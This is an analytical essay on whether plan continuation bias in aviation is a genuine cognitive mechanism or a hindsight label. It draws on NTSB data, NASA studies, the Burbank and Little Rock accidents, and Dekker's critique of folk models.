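# Is plan continuation bias a cognitive mechanism or a label applied in hindsight?

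## What is plan continuation bias, and where did the term come from?

Plan continuation bias is a term from aviation psychology for the tendency to carry on with a plan after conditions have changed enough to warrant a different one. Pilots call it "press-on-itis" or "get-home-itis". In the usual example, the weather worsens before landing, or the aircraft arrives too high or too fast, and the crew lands anyway instead of making a go-around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away to try again or divert. Some safety researchers treat the bias as a feature of human thinking that helps to cause accidents, while others see it as a judgement that investigators make once they know a flight ended badly.

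Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, which ran off the end of a runway at Burbank, California, on 5 March 2000, is a standard case. *Pressing the Approach* (Berman and Dismukes, 2006), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, describes how air traffic control brought the Boeing 737 in high and fast, with a tailwind. The airline wanted its aircraft to be within set limits for speed, descent rate, path and configuration by 1,000 feet. At that height, Flight 1455 was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. As it descended further, the ground-proximity warning system repeatedly sounded "sink rate" and "pull up". The captain thought he could land safely. The first officer could see that the approach was outside the limits and that the captain was doing all he could to correct it, and he said nothing. The aircraft touched down at 182 knots, more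 than 40 knots above its target speed, went through a blast fence and across a street, and stopped near a service station. Two passengers were seriously injured.

### From error to bias

A plan continuation error is a decision to continue with the original plan despite cues that conditions have changed. Plan continuation bias is the supposed tendency within the person that produces such decisions. Flight recorders and radar can show most of the behaviour that makes up the error, but the bias is an inferred cause, and other causes could lead to the same behaviour. The Burbank captain may not have noticed his speed (he told investigators he had no idea it was so high), may have noticed it and thought it manageable, or may have been unwilling to accept the delay of a go-around. The bias could also be present without an error, when a pilot continues out of habit and continuing happens to be right.

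Within about eight years, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and their collaborators went from describing an error to describing a bias. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, reported a common pattern in accident records in which crews decided to continue with their original plan when conditions suggested that other courses "might be more prudent". Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, thought the pattern suggested "a strong predisposition to 'go'" even in marginal situations. By 2006, Berman and Dismukes were writing of "a deep-rooted tendency of individuals" to continue even when changing circumstances "require a new plan". The claim had changed from a pattern in decisions to a trait of people. It had also become stronger, since the 1998 paper said only that a change of plan might be more prudent, not that circumstances required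 one.

### The accidents behind the figures

Orasanu and Martin used a set of accidents that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had assembled to study crew performance. For the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), staff began with the 293 accidents involving larger US airliners and cargo aircraft between 1978 and 1990. They kept the 75 that had led to a major investigation, then narrowed these to the 37 (one officially an incident) in which the Board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. Across the 37 they found 302 errors, between 3 and 19 per accident, counting anything a crew member did wrong, did inadequately or failed to do when it was necessary. Fifty-one of the errors were "tactical decision errors", which occurred in 25 of the 37 accidents,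 and captains made 49 of them.

The NASA group then reclassified the tactical decision errors. In *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, a companion paper with the same main title, Martin, Davison and colleagues (1998) reported that about three quarters of these errors were plan continuation errors. That would be about 38 errors, or about an eighth of the 302.

The three-quarters figure is a share of errors, not accidents, and one flight could supply several errors. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison quote it directly after stating that tactical decision errors contributed to two thirds of the accidents, so a reader may mistake it for a share of accidents. Besides improper decision-making in general, the NTSB's definition of a tactical decision error covered failing to change course in response to a signal and failing to heed warnings that suggested a change. The category was therefore bound to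 contain many continuations.

The coding had a similar effect. When an accident report blamed a crew for continuing an established course of action, the NTSB's rule was to record the error as a failure to act. One report had blamed a crew for continuing to descend well below decision height (the height at which a pilot must have the runway environment in sight or go around). The NTSB listed this as "Did not execute a go-around at decision height." Captains who were flying made 26 tactical errors of omission, and 16 of those, from 10 accidents, were failures to go around. The coder's rule can therefore determine whether an event is recorded as something the crew did or something it failed to do.

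The NTSB did not code errors of perception, attention, memory or reasoning, because such an error "rarely leaves a trace in the wreckage". The 1994 data can therefore show that crews continued, but they contain no direct evidence of why. The Board speculated that overconfidence, or the earlier decision to start on a course of action, may inhibit a captain from changing it, and thought this was probably relevant to the failures to go around from unstable approaches.

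Other researchers soon applied the category to other kinds of flying. Orasanu and colleagues cite an analysis of bad-weather accidents in private, charter and commuter operations that put the share with plan continuation errors at 62 per cent. They also cite a review of reports from pilots in the same sectors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme for reporting hazards. Among the reports about weather decisions, 35 per cent reflected such errors, and in about two thirds of those the pilots wrote that they should have done something differently. These reports are useful because they come mostly from people judging their own flights after a scare, rather than from accident investigators, but they are not a representative sample of decisions. Dismukes points out in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings* that filing a report under this scheme gives a pilot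 immunity from prosecution for the error, so pilots are more likely to report errors that might get them into trouble.

### Four suggested contributors

To explain why a trained crew would continue, Orasanu and Martin divide a pilot's decision into two parts. The first is situation assessment, which means working out what is happening, how risky it is and how much time is left. The second is choosing a course of action. They then offer four hypotheses about what might contribute to the pattern.

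The cues may be ambiguous. Weather often deteriorates gradually, and a crew may be slow to recognize how much it has changed. Ambiguity also makes a change of plan harder to justify, since the crew may have to defend the consequences of a diversion or a rejected take-off.

Crews may also underestimate the risk. A pilot who has landed many times in poor conditions at the same airport expects to succeed again, and usually does. Orasanu and Martin also draw on framing research, which found that people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. They ask whether pilots who see a diversion as a loss might therefore risk the landing.

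Goals can also conflict. Airlines want punctual arrivals and low fuel bills, and other pilots can add pressure. Finally, the crew may not think through the consequences of continuing, because stress and lack of time limit how far ahead anyone can project a situation.

None of these four is itself a preference for continuing. A crew with no attachment to its plan could misread a vague weather report or run short of time. Orasanu and Martin come closest to the later idea of a bias when they remark, under the heading of ambiguity, that crews are typically in a "go" frame of mind and need a substantial weight of evidence before they change a plan already under way.

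They also acknowledged the weakness of their material. In aviation, the quality of a decision is only loosely linked to its result, since one aircraft may land safely in conditions where the next is caught by windshear, a sudden change in the wind. An investigator who knows the result may show hindsight bias, judging the outcome to have been more foreseeable than it was, or outcome bias, judging the same decision more harshly because it turned out badly. (Orasanu and Martin use "hindsight bias" for defining errors by their consequences, which is closer to outcome bias.) Their remedy was to examine how a crew decided, not how the flight ended. Yet they had drawn the four contributors from accident reports, where the bad ending had already marked the decision as an error, and they conceded that nobody had shown that the same faults could be identified in a flight without a mishap. A note to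 the paper adds that they could not know how often pilots had continued in very similar circumstances without harm.

### The NASA study of 19 accidents

A second NASA project aimed to avoid judging crews by the outcome. In *The Limits of Expertise*, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2007) studied the 19 major US airline accidents between 1991 and 2000 in which the NTSB had found crew error to be a causal factor, devoting a chapter to each. Between them, they had experience in accident investigation, airline flying, and both laboratory and field work in cognitive psychology.

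Their method rests on what they call local rationality, the principle that people act reasonably given their knowledge, attention and goals at the time. In *The Limits of Expertise*, a presentation of the work, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) explain that they asked of each accident report why any airline crew in the same situation, knowing only what this crew knew, might be vulnerable to the same error. They accepted that nobody can know with certainty why a particular crew erred, but thought they could establish why pilots in general are vulnerable. Berman and Dismukes argue that at Burbank the excess height and speed were obvious but their consequence was not. No airliner display projected an aircraft's energy all the way to its stopping point on the runway, so the pilots had to estimate it from half a dozen separate cues while busy flying the approach.

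Plan continuation bias was among the most common themes in the study. Berman and Dismukes report that it was apparent in at least nine of the 19 accidents, including American Airlines Flight 1420, which crashed after landing in a thunderstorm at Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1999. They attribute the bias to three interacting components.

The social and organisational component includes the airline's competing goals and its actual working norms. If a company words its landing limits as strong suggestions, crews may bend them. Most of these landings succeed, so pilots come to accept greater risks without noticing. Another component is human cognition. People tend to risk a very unlikely disaster to avoid a certain but minor loss, such as the time and expense of a go-around. People who expect one situation are also slower to notice signs of another. The last component is incomplete or ambiguous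 information, which arrives in pieces that a busy pilot must remember and fit together.

This account overlaps heavily with the four contributors of 1998, but the word "bias" now has two meanings. In the article, the bias is a product of organisational, cognitive and informational conditions. In the presentation, Dismukes and colleagues call it an "unconscious cognitive bias" that may prevent a crew from noticing subtle cues and appears to grow stronger as an activity nears completion. They list it as one factor alongside social and organisational issues and misleading or missing cues. A bias of this second kind would be a cause in its own right, but if the bias is only the combined effect of the other conditions, naming it doesn't identify a further cause.

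### Three meanings of one name

Distinguishing three uses of the term clears up much of the confusion. Someone who attributes the Burbank accident to plan continuation bias may be judging an outcome, saying that the flight fits a pattern of behaviour, or naming a mental process that causes the pattern.

As a verdict, the statement means that the crew should have gone around. At Burbank, evidence other than the crash supports the verdict, because the approach had broken the airline's own limits while there was still time to climb away. The case is weaker near a thunderstorm, because Dismukes and colleagues note that no formula exists for when to break off and that company guidance is usually generic. Even a sound verdict doesn't establish the cause. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, recall that investigators in 1947 blamed a series of military crashes on pilot error, whereas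 the psychologists Fitts and Jones, who studied pilots' performance in the cockpit, traced the problem to systematic factors such as how pilots interpreted their instruments.

To establish that crews stick to their plans too often, a researcher must know how many crews met similar cues, how many changed their plan, and how many continued and landed without trouble. Neither the 37 accidents nor the 19 can provide these counts, because both sets include only flights that ended in accidents. "Nine of 19" is a share of crew-error accidents and can't be used to estimate the risk of continuing.

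The process is the hardest of the three to establish. If it exists, having a plan under way changes how a pilot notices or weighs evidence, so that the pilot continues where an equally skilled colleague with the same information, but no history with the plan, would not. Crews could show the pattern without any such process, for instance because their airline discourages go-arounds. Accident reports seldom show whether the process was involved. Dismukes conceded something similar when he discussed lapses of memory using the 19-accident review, cockpit observations and pilots' reports. He wrote that field studies cannot resolve questions about underlying cognitive processes, and that his own account of those processes was "of necessity quite speculative".

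## Why do critics say the bias is seen only in hindsight?

The idea of plan continuation bias came from accident reports, and some safety researchers think that working backwards from an accident can make ordinary behaviour look like a defect of thinking. Their argument comes from general work on human error. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, discusses crews' "decisions" to continue but never mentions plan continuation bias, so applying his argument to that bias extends a general point to a specific case.

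Investigators study a flight because it crashed, and they don't study a similar approach that ended safely in the same way. They work backwards from the crash and collect every sign of trouble that reached the crew. The crew may have received these signs minutes apart, by radio, by radar and through the windscreen, mixed with reassuring ones, but the report presents them together. Seen together, they seem to make a change of plan necessary. The crew kept to the plan, which now looks irrational, and the reviewer explains the irrationality with a bias. Nobody has found out how the crew weighed the signs as they came.

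Dekker describes several habits that lead reviewers to judge in hindsight. One is to pull remarks out of a long record and group them under a theme. When an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, investigators attributed the crew's errors partly to haste. They quoted the captain asking to keep the speed up in the descent, and a four-second exchange ten minutes later in which the pilots agreed to a straight-in landing. Dekker objects that these fragments came from more than half an hour of flying, that the pilots had separate reasons for each remark at the time, and that investigators grouped the remarks under "hurry" only afterwards.

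Another habit is to trace events back through a series of choices that the crew got wrong. Dekker argues that pilots seldom face such choices, because they are in the middle of ongoing activity that their expectations keep confirming. Other people's decisions to continue, he writes, "were likely nothing more than continuous behavior". A plan continuation error is defined as a decision to continue, so if a crew never saw itself as having a choice, a coder who records this error is recording a decision that the crew did not make.

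Reviewers also compare what the crew noticed with everything it could have noticed. After the Cali accident, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown it turning left towards the mountains. Dekker replies that data can be available without being observable. An instrument may display the right value, but a pilot who is busy with another task and expects something else may have no reason to look at it.

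### Local rationality

These researchers want to replace the backward reading with an account of local rationality. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook build this idea from two older ones. Allen Newell held that people use what they know to pursue their goals. Herbert Simon added that people have limits: they take in only some of the data, have only some of the knowledge, call only part of that to mind at any moment, and often have several conflicting goals. A person's actions can therefore be rational given their knowledge, attention and goals at the time, even if those actions are mistaken or don't match an outside standard such as a company policy.

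Woods and Cook use these limits to identify three assumptions that reviewers tend to make. The first is that a pilot who showed some knowledge in training must have had it in mind on the day. Research on inert knowledge contradicts this, since people often fail to recall in one setting what they can recite in another. The second is that a person who had the data must have understood what it meant. The third is that the priority of the most important goal was obvious, which reviewers assume because they know which goal turned out to matter most. When the crew's conduct still makes no sense to them, reviewers conclude that the crew did not try hard enough.

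The crash of a regional airliner at Dryden, Ontario, shows how much a review of this kind can miss. As Woods and Cook tell it, the aircraft could carry all its waiting passengers or enough fuel to reach its destination, but not both. The captain chose to leave some passengers behind and fly direct, but his company overruled him, had fuel removed, and made him stop at Dryden to refuel. Freezing rain started there. Safety rules forbade de-icing with an engine running. He could not shut the engines down, because the aircraft's auxiliary power unit did not work and the airport had no equipment for restarting them. After further delays he tried to take off with ice on the wings. Someone who knew only about the ice and the take-off would see a pilot pressing on regardless, but the official inquiry took four volumes to describe the constraints he faced.

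None of this shows that he weighed the danger well. Investigators can use local rationality to decide where to look, but it is not evidence against a bias, because it fits biased conduct as easily as sound conduct. Dekker writes that what people do makes sense to them at the time, since "otherwise they would not do it". That is also true of a pilot who dismisses a wind report because he is nearly home. Dekker also says that crews probably had no compelling reason to reassess their situation, or they would have done so. This assumes that people respond to compelling reasons when they have them, which believers in plan continuation bias deny.

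### What experiments on judges found

Experiments support the claim that hindsight distorts judgement. In the usual test for outcome bias, as Woods and Cook describe it, researchers give two groups the same account of what somebody did, but randomly assign one group a bad ending and the other a neutral one. The group that reads the bad ending judges the same decision more severely. Baron and Hershey named the effect in 1988.

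In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney had anaesthesiologists judge the care given in a set of cases. The anaesthesiologists consistently rated identical care as substandard when the case ended badly and as up to standard when the ending was neutral. They also rated care as less appropriate the more severe the outcome was.

In experiments on hindsight bias, participants estimate probabilities instead of giving a verdict. Fischhoff introduced a design in 1975 in which they read about a social or historical event and judge how likely each of several outcomes was. The researchers first tell some participants how the event ended, giving different people different endings in case one was more likely all along. They tell these participants to ignore the ending, or to answer as someone who didn't know it would. These participants still rate the ending they were given as more probable than people who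 weren't told how the event ended, and warning them about the effect does not remove it. People in such studies also overestimate what they would have foreseen and what others did foresee, and they misremember their own earlier predictions.

Outcome bias and hindsight bias could both contribute to a finding of plan continuation bias. Outcome bias makes the decision to land look worse, so the reviewer calls it an error. Hindsight bias makes the danger look more foreseeable, so the reviewer concludes that the crew had adequate warning and disregarded it. An error made despite adequate warning then seems to call for an explanation based on the crew's psychology.

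Participants in these studies were told of different endings at random, which gives good grounds for saying that knowledge of the ending caused the difference. It is harder to say how large the difference would be in an accident inquiry. Woods and Cook report the direction of the effects but not their size. An investigator also has months to work and a flight recorder to consult, which could correct a hasty impression or supply more cues that seem to point to the known ending. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) doubt how far biases found in students doing artificial tasks can explain a disaster that the researchers never examined. They were discussing biases in the people at the controls, but some of the same doubt should apply to extending Fischhoff's result to accident investigators. The anaesthesiologists are a closer parallel, because they were judging work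 in their own field.

The anaesthesia result doesn't show which group misjudged the care. If two groups rate the same care differently, at least one is wrong, but the group that read of the bad ending may have been too harsh or the other group too lenient. Outcome bias therefore predicts undeserved approval after a lucky landing as well as unfair blame after a crash, though critics of accident reports seldom need the prediction about approval.

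### Flight 1420 as the cues arrived

The NASA group saw the bias in the crash of American Airlines Flight 1420 at Little Rock on 1 June 1999, among other accidents. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420* (2001) gives the timing of events in enough detail for a reader to follow them as the crew experienced them.

The flight left Dallas/Fort Worth at about 22:40, more than two hours late. The first officer had earlier phoned the airline's dispatcher to suggest finding another aircraft or cancelling. At about 22:54 the dispatcher messaged the crew that the weather might be a factor on arrival and suggested hurrying to beat the thunderstorms. The first officer told investigators that nobody discussed delaying or diverting, though the flight's paperwork listed two alternative airports. Around 23:04, controllers broadcast a warning of severe thunderstorms over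 an area that included Little Rock. Just before 23:26 the captain said they had to get there quickly, and the pilots remarked on lightning. A minute later they could see the city.

At 23:34 the tower controller told the pilots that a thunderstorm northwest of the airport was moving through the area, with the wind at 28 knots and gusts to 44. The first officer thought the weather was about 15 miles from the airport and that there was "some time" to make the approach. The pilots then discussed the airline's limit for crosswind, the part of the wind that blows across the runway. The captain said it was 20 knots for a wet runway, and the first officer said 25. When the first officer took out the manual to check, the captain signalled to him to put it away. The captain's figure was correct, but after a crash his signal can look like he was dismissing a safeguard.

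At 23:39 the controller, who thought the aircraft's weather radar was much better than his own, asked what the crew could see. The first officer answered that the storm was coming their way but was farther off than the controller believed. About half a minute later the controller passed on a windshear alert. In response, the crew asked to land in the opposite direction, on runway 4R, to have a headwind.

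To line up with that runway, the aircraft first had to turn away from the airport. Berman and Dismukes note in their Flight Safety Foundation article that its radar pointed away from the storm for several minutes. At 23:42:27 the controller reported that a second part of the storm was apparently moving through, with gusts to 34 knots. The first officer could see the airport between clouds, and the crew accepted a shorter, visual approach. A minute and a half later, the next wind report was 21 knots with no gusts. But the captain had trouble finding the runway, and at 23:44:30, with a cloud in the way, the crew gave up the visual approach and took headings for an instrument approach.

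The crew received the worst weather information within half a minute. At 23:46:52 the captain said, "aw, we're goin' right into this." At the same moment the controller reported heavy rain at the airport, visibility below a mile, and a runway visual range of 3,000 feet. At 23:47:08 the controller gave the wind as 350 degrees at 30 knots, gusting to 45. The first officer read it back as 030 degrees at 45 knots. The error matters because the runway, numbered 4, pointed towards roughly 040 degrees. The wind the controller reported would have blown across it at about 23 knots, and at 34 in the gusts, which was over the limit. The wind in the read-back would have blown almost straight down the runway, with a crosswind of about 8 knots. We cannot tell from the recording whether the captain was working from the controller's words or the first officer's.

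At 23:47:22 the captain objected that they could not land with a visual range of 3,000 feet. The first officer answered with a figure of 2,400, and the captain said, "okay, fine." The exchange makes sense if 2,400 feet was the minimum for the approach. On that reading, the captain raised a reason to stop and withdrew it when the first officer's reply seemed to resolve it. He called for the landing gear 22 seconds later, and the aircraft touched down at 23:50:20.

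### The same cues assembled afterwards

The evidence against continuing looks overwhelming when listed together: a warning from the dispatcher, a broadcast about severe thunderstorms, lightning ahead, gusts to 44 knots, a windshear alert, a second storm cell, a runway lost from view, heavy rain, poor visibility and a crosswind above the company's limit. That list leaves out the first officer's impression that the storm was still some way off, the report of calmer wind, the minutes without useful radar and the misread wind. A reviewer looking for the point where the crew should have turned back has little reason to include them.

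According to the NTSB, one probable cause was the crew's failure to discontinue the approach "when severe thunderstorms and their associated hazards" had moved into the airport area. This wording suggests that the storm's arrival was plain at a particular moment. Berman and Dismukes, who believe in plan continuation bias, acknowledge that this clarity comes from assembling the cues in hindsight. They write that the information available at the time was incomplete and ambiguous, and that even a radar pointed the right way doesn't show the winds spreading out from a thunderstorm.

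One could also repeat the exercise that Dekker criticizes in the Cali report and make a theme of haste out of four remarks spread over more than 50 minutes. The dispatcher suggested hurrying at 22:54, the captain spoke of getting there quickly at 23:25, and the first officer offered to keep the approach tight at 23:42 and again at 23:45. But a pattern that someone notices afterwards may still have been there at the time, and here the theme isn't only the reviewer's invention. The crew acknowledged the dispatcher's suggestion, and the first officer later said that near the end they felt some urgency to land because the weather was "up against" the airport.

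Following the cues in order weakens the case against the crew for most of the approach, but much less for the last three and a half minutes. The captain's remark at 23:46:52 shows that he had recognized the storm by then, and hindsight can't explain the crew's own words. According to Berman and Dismukes, heavy rain later hid the runway for a moment, the captain struggled with the crosswind from 200 feet down, and the first officer thought about telling him to go around. If he did speak, it was too softly to be heard. The question for this stretch is why the crew continued after seeing the danger. The NTSB cited fatigue and the stress of trying to land in such conditions as contributing factors, and the pilots had been awake for more than 16 hours. A growing reluctance to abandon an approach that was almost finished would also fit.

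Another error came between the decision to continue and the crash. The crew forgot to arm the spoilers, panels on the wings that rise after touchdown and help the brakes to grip. In a statement published by Breaking Travel News as *American Airlines Response To NTSB Conclusions In Flight 1420 Accident*, the airline said the NTSB had found this to be the single most important reason the aircraft could not stop on the runway. American Airlines had an interest in how people read the report, but if it described the finding correctly, the same approach with the spoilers armed might have ended in a rough landing. The flight would then not have been among the NASA group's 19 accidents, and nobody would have cited it as an example of the bias. However, Berman and Dismukes think the rush and workload of continuing in bad weather helped make the crew forget the spoilers. If so, the crash is some evidence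 against the decision to continue, though much weaker evidence than a reviewer who already knows the outcome is likely to think.

### What the argument leaves open

Orasanu and Martin, who described plan continuation errors, acknowledged this problem themselves in 1998. They warned that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of a decision, and admitted that whether anyone can identify a faulty process without a bad outcome "remains unanswered". As a remedy, they proposed using pilots' incident reports to trace the same cues and processes in flights that had no accident. This would help only in part, because the pilots who write such reports also know how their flights ended.

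The same paper offers a more useful test, which does not depend on the result. Where a crew has several legitimate options, Orasanu and Martin would call the process faulty only if it left out readily available options, ignored relevant constraints or failed to project the consequences. The crew of Flight 1420, for example, had two alternative airports listed before take-off and, on the first officer's account, never discussed them. A reviewer could have marked that as a weakness even if the aircraft had landed safely. The test still requires some care, since a pilot may consider an option without mentioning it, and a reviewer who knows about the crash will be quicker to decide that an option deserved discussion.

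Critics of the old reports have also described real failures to revise an assessment or plan. Woods and Cook use the word "fixation" for cases in which people hold on to an assessment or a course of action despite opportunities to change it. The first assessment is usually sensible, given what the person knows at the time. Later evidence points to a different one, but the person misses, discounts or reinterprets that evidence. Woods and Cook say this happens when people apply methods that normally work well to a problem that doesn't suit them, and they report that it usually takes someone with a fresh view of the situation to break the fixation. That finding suggests that a person's history with a problem can change how they read new evidence, which is close to what plan continuation bias would require.

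Proof that reviewers are biased by hindsight makes their verdicts less informative but doesn't reverse them. If a reviewer would condemn nearly any approach that ended in a crash, her condemnation of Flight 1420 is weak evidence against the crew, but it gives no reason to think they judged well. Showing that pilots are free of plan continuation bias would require evidence about pilots. The hindsight experiments even give some reason to doubt that pilots in general are exempt, since they show people failing to set aside something they already believe when explicitly told to.

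The objection also applies to blaming organizations, which critics of "pilot error" may not want. *Behind Human Error* opens with a parable in which a machine blows up and enlightened visitors blame the managers and designers instead of the operator. The managers protest that they could not have known the consequences, and someone in the crowd points out that the visitors also have "the benefit of hindsight". The visitors have no good answer. An investigator who blames a careless airline instead of a biased captain has still chosen the case by its outcome, and the airline's earlier decisions will look as obviously wrong as the captain's did.

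## Does the term explain behaviour or only rename it?

"Plan continuation bias" may only be another name for continuing with a plan. This objection could apply even if an investigator never learned how a flight ended. It comes from work on other popular terms in safety research. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that their field is prone to using folk models, everyday notions that pass for scientific explanations but only rename what needs explaining. Their main example is automation-induced complacency, the idea that people who supervise a reliable machine come to trust it too much and stop checking it.

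"Human Factors and Folk Models" criticises folk models on three grounds. They replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, they cannot be proved wrong, and people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover.

Dekker (2002), in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, a handbook for accident investigators, discusses a 1973 crash in which an airliner approaching Boston in rapidly changing weather hit a seawall about a kilometre short of the runway, killing all 89 people on board. The NTSB explained that small discrepancies had accumulated, none critical in itself. The first officer, who was flying, had been preoccupied with his flight director, an instrument that shows the pilot where to steer, and had paid too little attention to altitude, heading and speed. Dekker thinks that investigators today would probably cite the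 first officer's complacency and the crew's "loss of situation awareness", meaning that they lost track of what was happening. Either label fits the same facts, which he takes as a sign that both are too vague. He prefers the NTSB's explanation because other people can check it against the evidence.

### The charges applied to plan continuation bias

On its own, the statement that a crew continued because of plan continuation bias clearly only renames the behaviour, since by definition it means that the crew continued because of a tendency to continue. *Continuation Bias*, an aviation reference article, adds another label. It describes a bias that keeps the pilot from detecting cues or grasping what they imply, which causes a breakdown in situational awareness, which can cause a poor decision. A reader still doesn't learn what the pilot was looking at or what he took a wind report to mean.

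Berman and Dismukes also come close to renaming the behaviour when they suggest that the bias underlies press-on-itis. They cite a Flight Safety Foundation task force that identified press-on-itis in 42 per cent of a set of accidents and incidents. Since pilots use "press-on-itis" for the same behaviour, that figure measures how often reviewers saw crews pressing on, but not why the crews did so.

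However, Berman and Dismukes also break the bias into components, as Dekker and Hollnagel would want. Some are easy to check, such as whether an airline wrote its approach limits as rules or as suggestions. Others are harder to observe. Berman and Dismukes say that pilots who get away with many deviations "unconsciously recalibrate" their sense of risk, and they explain part of plan continuation bias by another bias, "expectation bias". The first charge therefore applies to the one-line version, but only partly to the NASA study.

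Whether the claim can be proved wrong depends on how people use it. Suppose a reviewer believes that all pilots have the bias. If a crew continues and crashes, the reviewer takes that as confirmation. If a crew continues and lands safely, the reviewer concludes that they had the bias and were lucky, and if they divert, that they had it and overcame it. No flight could count against this belief. Berman and Dismukes leave room for such reasoning, since they call the bias powerful but say that crews can counter it once they acknowledge it.

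Even so, plan continuation has an advantage over complacency. A flight recorder shows whether an aircraft continued or went around, whereas no single action shows that a pilot was complacent. The claim also becomes testable once someone says when the tendency should be strong. The NASA group suggested that it grows as an activity nears completion. If pilots who received the same bad news at different points in a flight were equally ready to change their plan, that would count against this suggestion. The second charge holds when people use the bias to explain any flight they like, but not when they predict where it will appear.

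An article in Vertical, a helicopter magazine, lists several causes of plan continuation bias, including a captain who ignores the first officer, reluctance to waste what has already been invested, fixation on a goal, and closeness to the destination. The first doesn't fit a tendency within one person very well. If the first officer points out flaws in the plan and the captain overrules her, one of the two already wants to change it, and the aircraft continues because the captain outranks her. The term has also spread beyond aviation. In *Plan Continuation Bias*, Geraghty applies it to his own attempt to run a workshop while ill, which he puts down to sunk costs, social pressure and a habit of pushing through.

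Wide use isn't a fault in itself. If having a plan under way changes how people weigh evidence, it should do so in seminar rooms as well as cockpits. Geraghty's story does fit the definition of the behaviour, since he had a plan, his condition had changed, and he could have postponed. But someone who is embarrassed to cancel and a pilot who has misread the wind may continue for different reasons, and explaining both by the same bias hides that difference. The third charge holds wherever writers apply the supposed cause to a new setting without new evidence for it.

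### Going round in a circle

One explanation for why the crew of Flight 1420 carried on towards a thunderstorm is that they had plan continuation bias. This explanation is circular, because the only evidence that they had the bias is that they carried on.

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned of this circular reasoning in a related debate. He thought that researchers who treat situation awareness as an object inside a person risk presenting it as the cause of itself. He still found the term valuable as a description of a phenomenon, because it encourages research into how a system's design affects how people perform. By the same reasoning, "plan continuation" is a reasonable name for what the crews at Burbank and Little Rock did, as long as nobody treats the name as an explanation.

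A defender of the term could reply that some good explanations look circular. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile is informative, even if we only learned it was fragile when it broke. It means that part of the cause was in the glass and that similar glasses would break under similar blows. Likewise, a diagnosis of plan continuation bias might mean that many other crews would have continued too. Berman and Dismukes similarly think that almost any experienced crew would have been vulnerable.

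Read this way, the claim is more than a label because it applies to flights other than the one that crashed. The crash alone therefore can't establish it, and researchers have to study other crews. They would also have to rule out simpler causes. If nearly every crew continues in a certain situation, the cause may be something they all face, such as a misleading display or a company policy, rather than a preference for the existing plan.

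Dekker says that before investigators rely on a psychological label, they should show which behaviour is evidence for it and how that behaviour led to the accident. Berman and Dismukes explain the link to the accident quite well for Flight 1420, where they trace the forgotten spoilers to the workload of continuing. The evidence for the bias itself is weaker, because it shows that the crew continued but doesn't distinguish a bias towards continuing from other reasons they may have had.

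### Both sides use labels

Berman and Dismukes complain that when pilots press on with an approach, people too often attribute it to complacency or to intentional deviation from standards, "but these terms are labels, not explanations." In the next sentence they write that, to understand why experienced pilots continue, one must examine plan continuation bias. They don't say why their objection doesn't apply to this term too.

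The best defence is that an investigator who writes "complacency" tends to stop at the pilot's attitude, while their analysis goes on to the airline's guidelines and the cockpit displays. But somebody could analyse complacency in the same way. Dekker describes a VIP jet whose pilots supposedly ignored a warning light before violent oscillations killed seven passengers. The aircraft had been flying with the fault for a long time, and the crew had no checklist for the light. Those details make the pilots' response easier to understand, whether or not anyone calls the pilots complacent. In both cases the details explain the behaviour, so they give little reason to prefer one name to the other.

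Dekker has a similar difficulty. In the third edition of his handbook, the chapter *Explaining the Patterns of Breakdown* lists plan continuation, fixation and fatigue among the issues that could guide an investigator. It then discusses "loss of situation awareness" and "complacency", and advises readers "don't use these things". The matching chapter of the second edition, *So What Went Wrong?*, even calls plan continuation one of several "mechanisms", and a few lines later tells readers to avoid folk modelling.

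His treatment of plan continuation in the first edition shows why he might think it deserves better. In his account, people's understanding drifts away from the actual situation, almost always because of the order and quality of the cues. The early cues that the plan is safe are compelling, unambiguous and sustained, while the later cues that something has changed are weaker, harder to process, ambiguous or contradictory. He doesn't use the word "bias" or propose any preference for continuing, so his account could also explain why a pilot with no attachment to the plan continues with it.

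Dekker adds that people working in a changing situation face a trade-off. If they revise their assessment at every small sign of change, they run out of time and fall behind events. A stable assessment gives them a framework for interpreting new information, but they may hold on to it too long. Some stability is therefore necessary, and it will sometimes lead to mistakes.

He also rejects the older label "confirmation bias" for this pattern. The label implies people seek only information that supports what they already believe, but he says there is little evidence of this from complex work, where people mostly interpret cues as they come in. It also implies that they consider no alternative, whereas he thinks they almost always have one ready, such as what to do if the weather prevents a landing.

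Dekker's explanation does more than rename the behaviour. It predicts strong early cues in favour of the plan and weaker, vaguer cues of trouble later, and other researchers could rate those cues and find that they don't fit. Burbank fits poorly because the aircraft was already high and fast several miles out, even if the crew couldn't easily tell whether they would get the approach under control. Dekker's "almost always" allows for exceptions, and an investigator who found his pattern in every case would be repeating the mistake he warns against.

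Dekker offers a plausible cause for plan continuation, but his definition still depends on hindsight. He describes plan continuation as continuing in the face of cues that "together, in hindsight, warranted changing the plan". He may have included "in hindsight" to remind readers that the judgement belongs to the reviewer and not to the crew. Even so, a reviewer who follows this wording can identify the pattern only after learning how the situation developed.

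### The reply from researchers who measure such things

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended three other concepts against the charges: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They had a stake in the argument, since the critics had also mocked their framework for designing automated systems as "abracadabra". They argued that a large body of experiments supports all three concepts. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiological signals and self-reports, and can supplement these measures with computational models. They also argued that the concepts are falsifiable, distinct from performance, and useful for predicting how people and systems will perform.

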